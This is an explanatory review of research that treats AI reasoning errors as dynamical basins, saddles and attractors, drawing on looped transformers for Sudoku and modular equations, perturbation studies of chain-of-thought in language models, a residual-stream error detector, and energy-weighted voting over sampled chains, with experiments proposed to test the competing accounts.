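Lai and colleagues decoded the hidden states of the slow runs and found that these runs spent time near almost correct answers. In Sudoku these were grids with a repeated digit, and in mazes they were dead ends. The runs then left and reached the true solution, so the almost correct answers behaved as saddles.

Lai and colleagues also measured how far neighbouring runs drifted apart before they came back together. The runs drifted further apart on puzzles where the decoded answer changed more often during a run. We should expect some correlation because both quantities come from the decoded answers, but the result is consistent with runs trying different candidates before they agree.

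They then trained a small looped transformer from scratch to see where the saddles come from. Each problem had eight equations in eight unknowns, each unknown being 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic modulo 3, so there were 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model had several stable fixed points for one problem, most of them wrong. Different starting points led to different wrong answers, and small changes to the hidden state shrank over the loops.

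This is the clearest example of basins for wrong answers among the studies covered so far. With the problem held fixed, the states converge, the effects of small perturbations fade, and boundaries separate the outcomes.

About 150,000 steps into training, the model began to solve the problems. The wrong fixed points lost their stability and became saddles, and runs started to reach the correct answer by indirect routes. The fractal maps appeared at the same time. Only the unknowns that required several steps of algebra showed the chaotic behaviour, not those the model could fill in by direct substitution.

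In this model, then, stable wrong answers occurred only before it learned to do the task. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model might be partway through a similar change, since it solves about half its puzzles and lingers near wrong grids in many runs. Counting the unstable directions at those grids throughout training would test this guess.

### When the looped model writes language

Looped language models, unlike Sudoku models, can answer questions about capitals. Geiping and colleagues trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that running Huginn for up to 50 loops improved its results on reasoning benchmarks. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), by Geiping and colleagues, reports that Huginn settles at different speeds in different contexts and that different starting states lead to the same result,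 a property called path independence.

Path independence counts against the idea that a false answer has its own basin. Suppose a looped model gets the Myanmar prompt and settles at the same vector from every starting state. There would then be only one basin, and the model would output "Yangon" or "Naypyidaw" from the same fixed point, depending on the random draw.

However, the state may not settle exactly. *Solve the Loop* (2026) compares Parcae with models trained to reach a fixed point. Those models converged to a single state within 8 to 16 iterations, while Parcae approached a stable state more slowly and kept drifting. Lai and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring when the decoded answer stopped changing, whether or not the hidden state had also stopped.

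One could test this directly by giving Huginn questions with known answers, running each question from many random initial states and recording where the hidden state settles. If a question has two fixed points, one that gives the right answer and one that gives a wrong answer, that would be the first good example of the basin account in a language model. If it has only one, the error must come from the fixed point itself or from sampling.

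### Small pushes to a written chain

Jaca and colleagues tested how sensitive a written chain of reasoning is to small changes in its starting point. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model, and always chose its most likely next token. They added tiny random vectors to the prompt's token vectors and compared the resulting chains.

In a chaotic system, the distance d between two nearby trajectories grows roughly as

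d(t) = d(0) e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.1, the gap doubles about every seven steps. A negative exponent means that the gap shrinks.

In about 90% of pairs of chains, both began with identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank, which gave a negative exponent. Then the two chains diverged at a token, and the distance jumped. An exponential curve generally fitted this poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also counted the tokens written before the first difference.

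The period of identical text comes close to the fourth test from the opening section, because the written tokens match while the hidden states differ slightly. A shrinking gap between those states looks like recovery, but we can't conclude from it that the push would have faded completely. The push remains in the prompt's vectors, where later tokens can still attend to it, and the comparison ends as soon as the push changes a token.

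The size of the attention window had an unexpected effect on whether the chains diverged. When the model could attend only to a few recent tokens, they diverged almost at once. With a medium window they never diverged, because both runs had filled the window with identical text by the time the altered prompt left it. With a large window, they diverged later. Kaplanski's text loops recovered for much the same reason, once the inserted text had left the window.

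Within a single forward pass, a push grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level in the middle and shrank in the last few. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to that of the original push, so there was no sign of a threshold at the sizes tested. The late shrinkage could reflect convergence, although Jaca and colleagues interpret it as the network committing to its next token.

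They describe the model as operating near the edge of chaos. The evidence for sensitivity is good, but one differing token is enough to make two texts diverge, and texts with different wording can still reach the same answer. Their main analysis doesn't compare correct chains with wrong ones. To test whether wrong chains are trapped, an experimenter could disturb a chain just after its first mistake, let it continue many times and grade the final answers. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes existing measures of how often a written chain revisits a state or stalls there, which could show whether the disturbed chains return to the same mistake.

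### A region without a pull

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* doesn't supply the missing comparison. Its detector finds errors on reasoning benchmarks, but it scores the benchmark's own candidate answers, not chains of reasoning that the model wrote.

The detector uses two kinds of position as well as the displacements between layers. One is the direction of the hidden state at six layers. The other is its region, which the detector finds by compressing the states of the answer's last token and assigning the result to the nearest of 128 learned points. The table shows how well a majority vote within each region predicts whether a candidate is correct, after training on ARC-Challenge.

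| Benchmark | Always guessing the commoner label | Accuracy from region alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | 50.0% | 88.2% | 38.2 |
| VitaminC | 54.4% | 62.8% | 8.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 75.0% | 81.2% | 6.2 |
| FACTOR-expert | 75.0% | 76.1% | 1.1 |

The region carries a lot of information about Story Cloze, where the task is to pick the right ending for a short story, and almost none about FACTOR-expert. If the vote was scored on the same items used to choose each region's label, it couldn't have done worse than always guessing the more common label, so the small gains would mean little.

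Several controls support the detector as a whole. Making the displacement network four times as wide didn't close the gap between it and the full detector. The full detector's three internal summaries contained far less information about the wording of the answers than the raw hidden states did. On Qwen2.5-14B, the full detector averaged 82.3% on reasoning, compared with 68.8% for a single-layer probe. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scores were 82.2% and 74.1%. Both models are larger than those used in most of the basin studies.

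These results don't require attraction, because the regions would exist around any set of points, like the Voronoi cells in Cherukuri and Varshney's proof. Every region that the factual answers used also appeared among the reasoning answers. The paper presents this as a sign that the two kinds of error share a coordinate, but the codebook was trained on science questions, so there were no separate regions for factual answers. The study didn't alter any hidden states, so we don't know whether moving a state from one region to another would change an answer.

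### Are correct chains the wide basins?

In *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Awadhiya proposes that correct chains of reasoning occupy deep, wide basins, while hallucinations occupy sharp, unstable minima. Akarlar, by contrast, holds that the false basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

Awadhiya's method samples several chains and gives each one a weight

P ∝ e^(−βE)

where E is an energy computed from the entropy of the chain's trajectory and β sets how strongly low energy counts. Suppose one chain has energy 1.0 and answers 42, while two chains have energy 1.5 and answer 40. With β = 2, the first chain has 2.7 times the weight of each of the others, so 42 wins the weighted vote. With β = 1 it has only 1.65 times the weight, and 40 wins. With β = 0 the energies have no effect and the method becomes an ordinary majority vote.

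The method raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 84.7% to 90.1%. This gain alone doesn't show that the basin account is correct, because voting can improve accuracy without using energies. If a model were right 85% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a majority of five answers would be right about 97% of the time. Real mistakes on one problem aren't independent, so the benefit would be smaller. The informative comparison is between the chosen β and β = 0 on the same sampled chains.

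The weighting also doesn't change any chain, because the chains are already complete when they receive their weights. Awadhiya nonetheless describes the weighting as relaxing the system into a solution. Evidence of a wide basin would require disturbing correct and wrong chains partway through and finding that the correct ones recover from larger disturbances.

Energy may be a poor guide to truth. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) tested a separate model that reasons by lowering a learned energy. On arithmetic, the correlation between its final energy and the size of its error was only 0.073, so energy accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in error. Ren and Liu had more success with a different energy, the number of repeated digits in a Sudoku grid. This energy had a shallow dip at a wrong fixed point, rose slightly along the path toward the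 solution and then fell to zero. But unlike an entropy, it counts violations of the rules.

Awadhiya and Akarlar are probably measuring different things. Awadhiya's widths describe the model's output distribution over whole chains of reasoning, on problems it usually solves. Akarlar swapped hidden states after one word, on prompts that mostly produced false answers. In both cases, the more common answer would look like the wider basin. Phi-3.5 usually solves GSM8K problems, so its correct chains should dominate, whereas the Myanmar prompt usually produced the wrong answer, "Yangon".

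The disagreement could be tested on problems that Phi-3.5 usually gets wrong. If its rare correct chains still had lower energy than the common wrong ones, the energy would reflect correctness as well as frequency. If the wrong chains had lower energy, the weighting would make their answers more likely to be selected.

### From puzzles to facts

The looped models show that a neural network can learn stable wrong answers, and that ordinary training can turn them into states that a run passes through without getting stuck. Lai and colleagues call slowdowns an inevitable result of hard problems in modern AI models, but their experiments cover only looped models. In a model that writes its reasoning, each step becomes part of the input, so a wrong step stays in the text even if the model later rejects it.

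The puzzles also differ from factual questions in that a wrong Sudoku grid can contain evidence of its own error, such as two 7s in one row. A model that has learned the rules can use that evidence to move away from the grid, which may be why almost correct grids become saddles. The false statement "The capital of Myanmar is Yangon" breaks no rule in the prompt, so only stored knowledge of the right answer could push a model away from it, and that knowledge may be weak or missing.

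Written mathematics falls between these cases, because a wrong sum can contradict an earlier line or fail a check. If contradictions make errors unstable, a model should recover more often from mistakes that conflict with something in its context than from mistakes made with equal confidence that don't. An experimenter could test this by inserting false steps into otherwise correct chains. Half of the steps would contradict an earlier line, and the two halves would be matched on the probability the model assigns to them.
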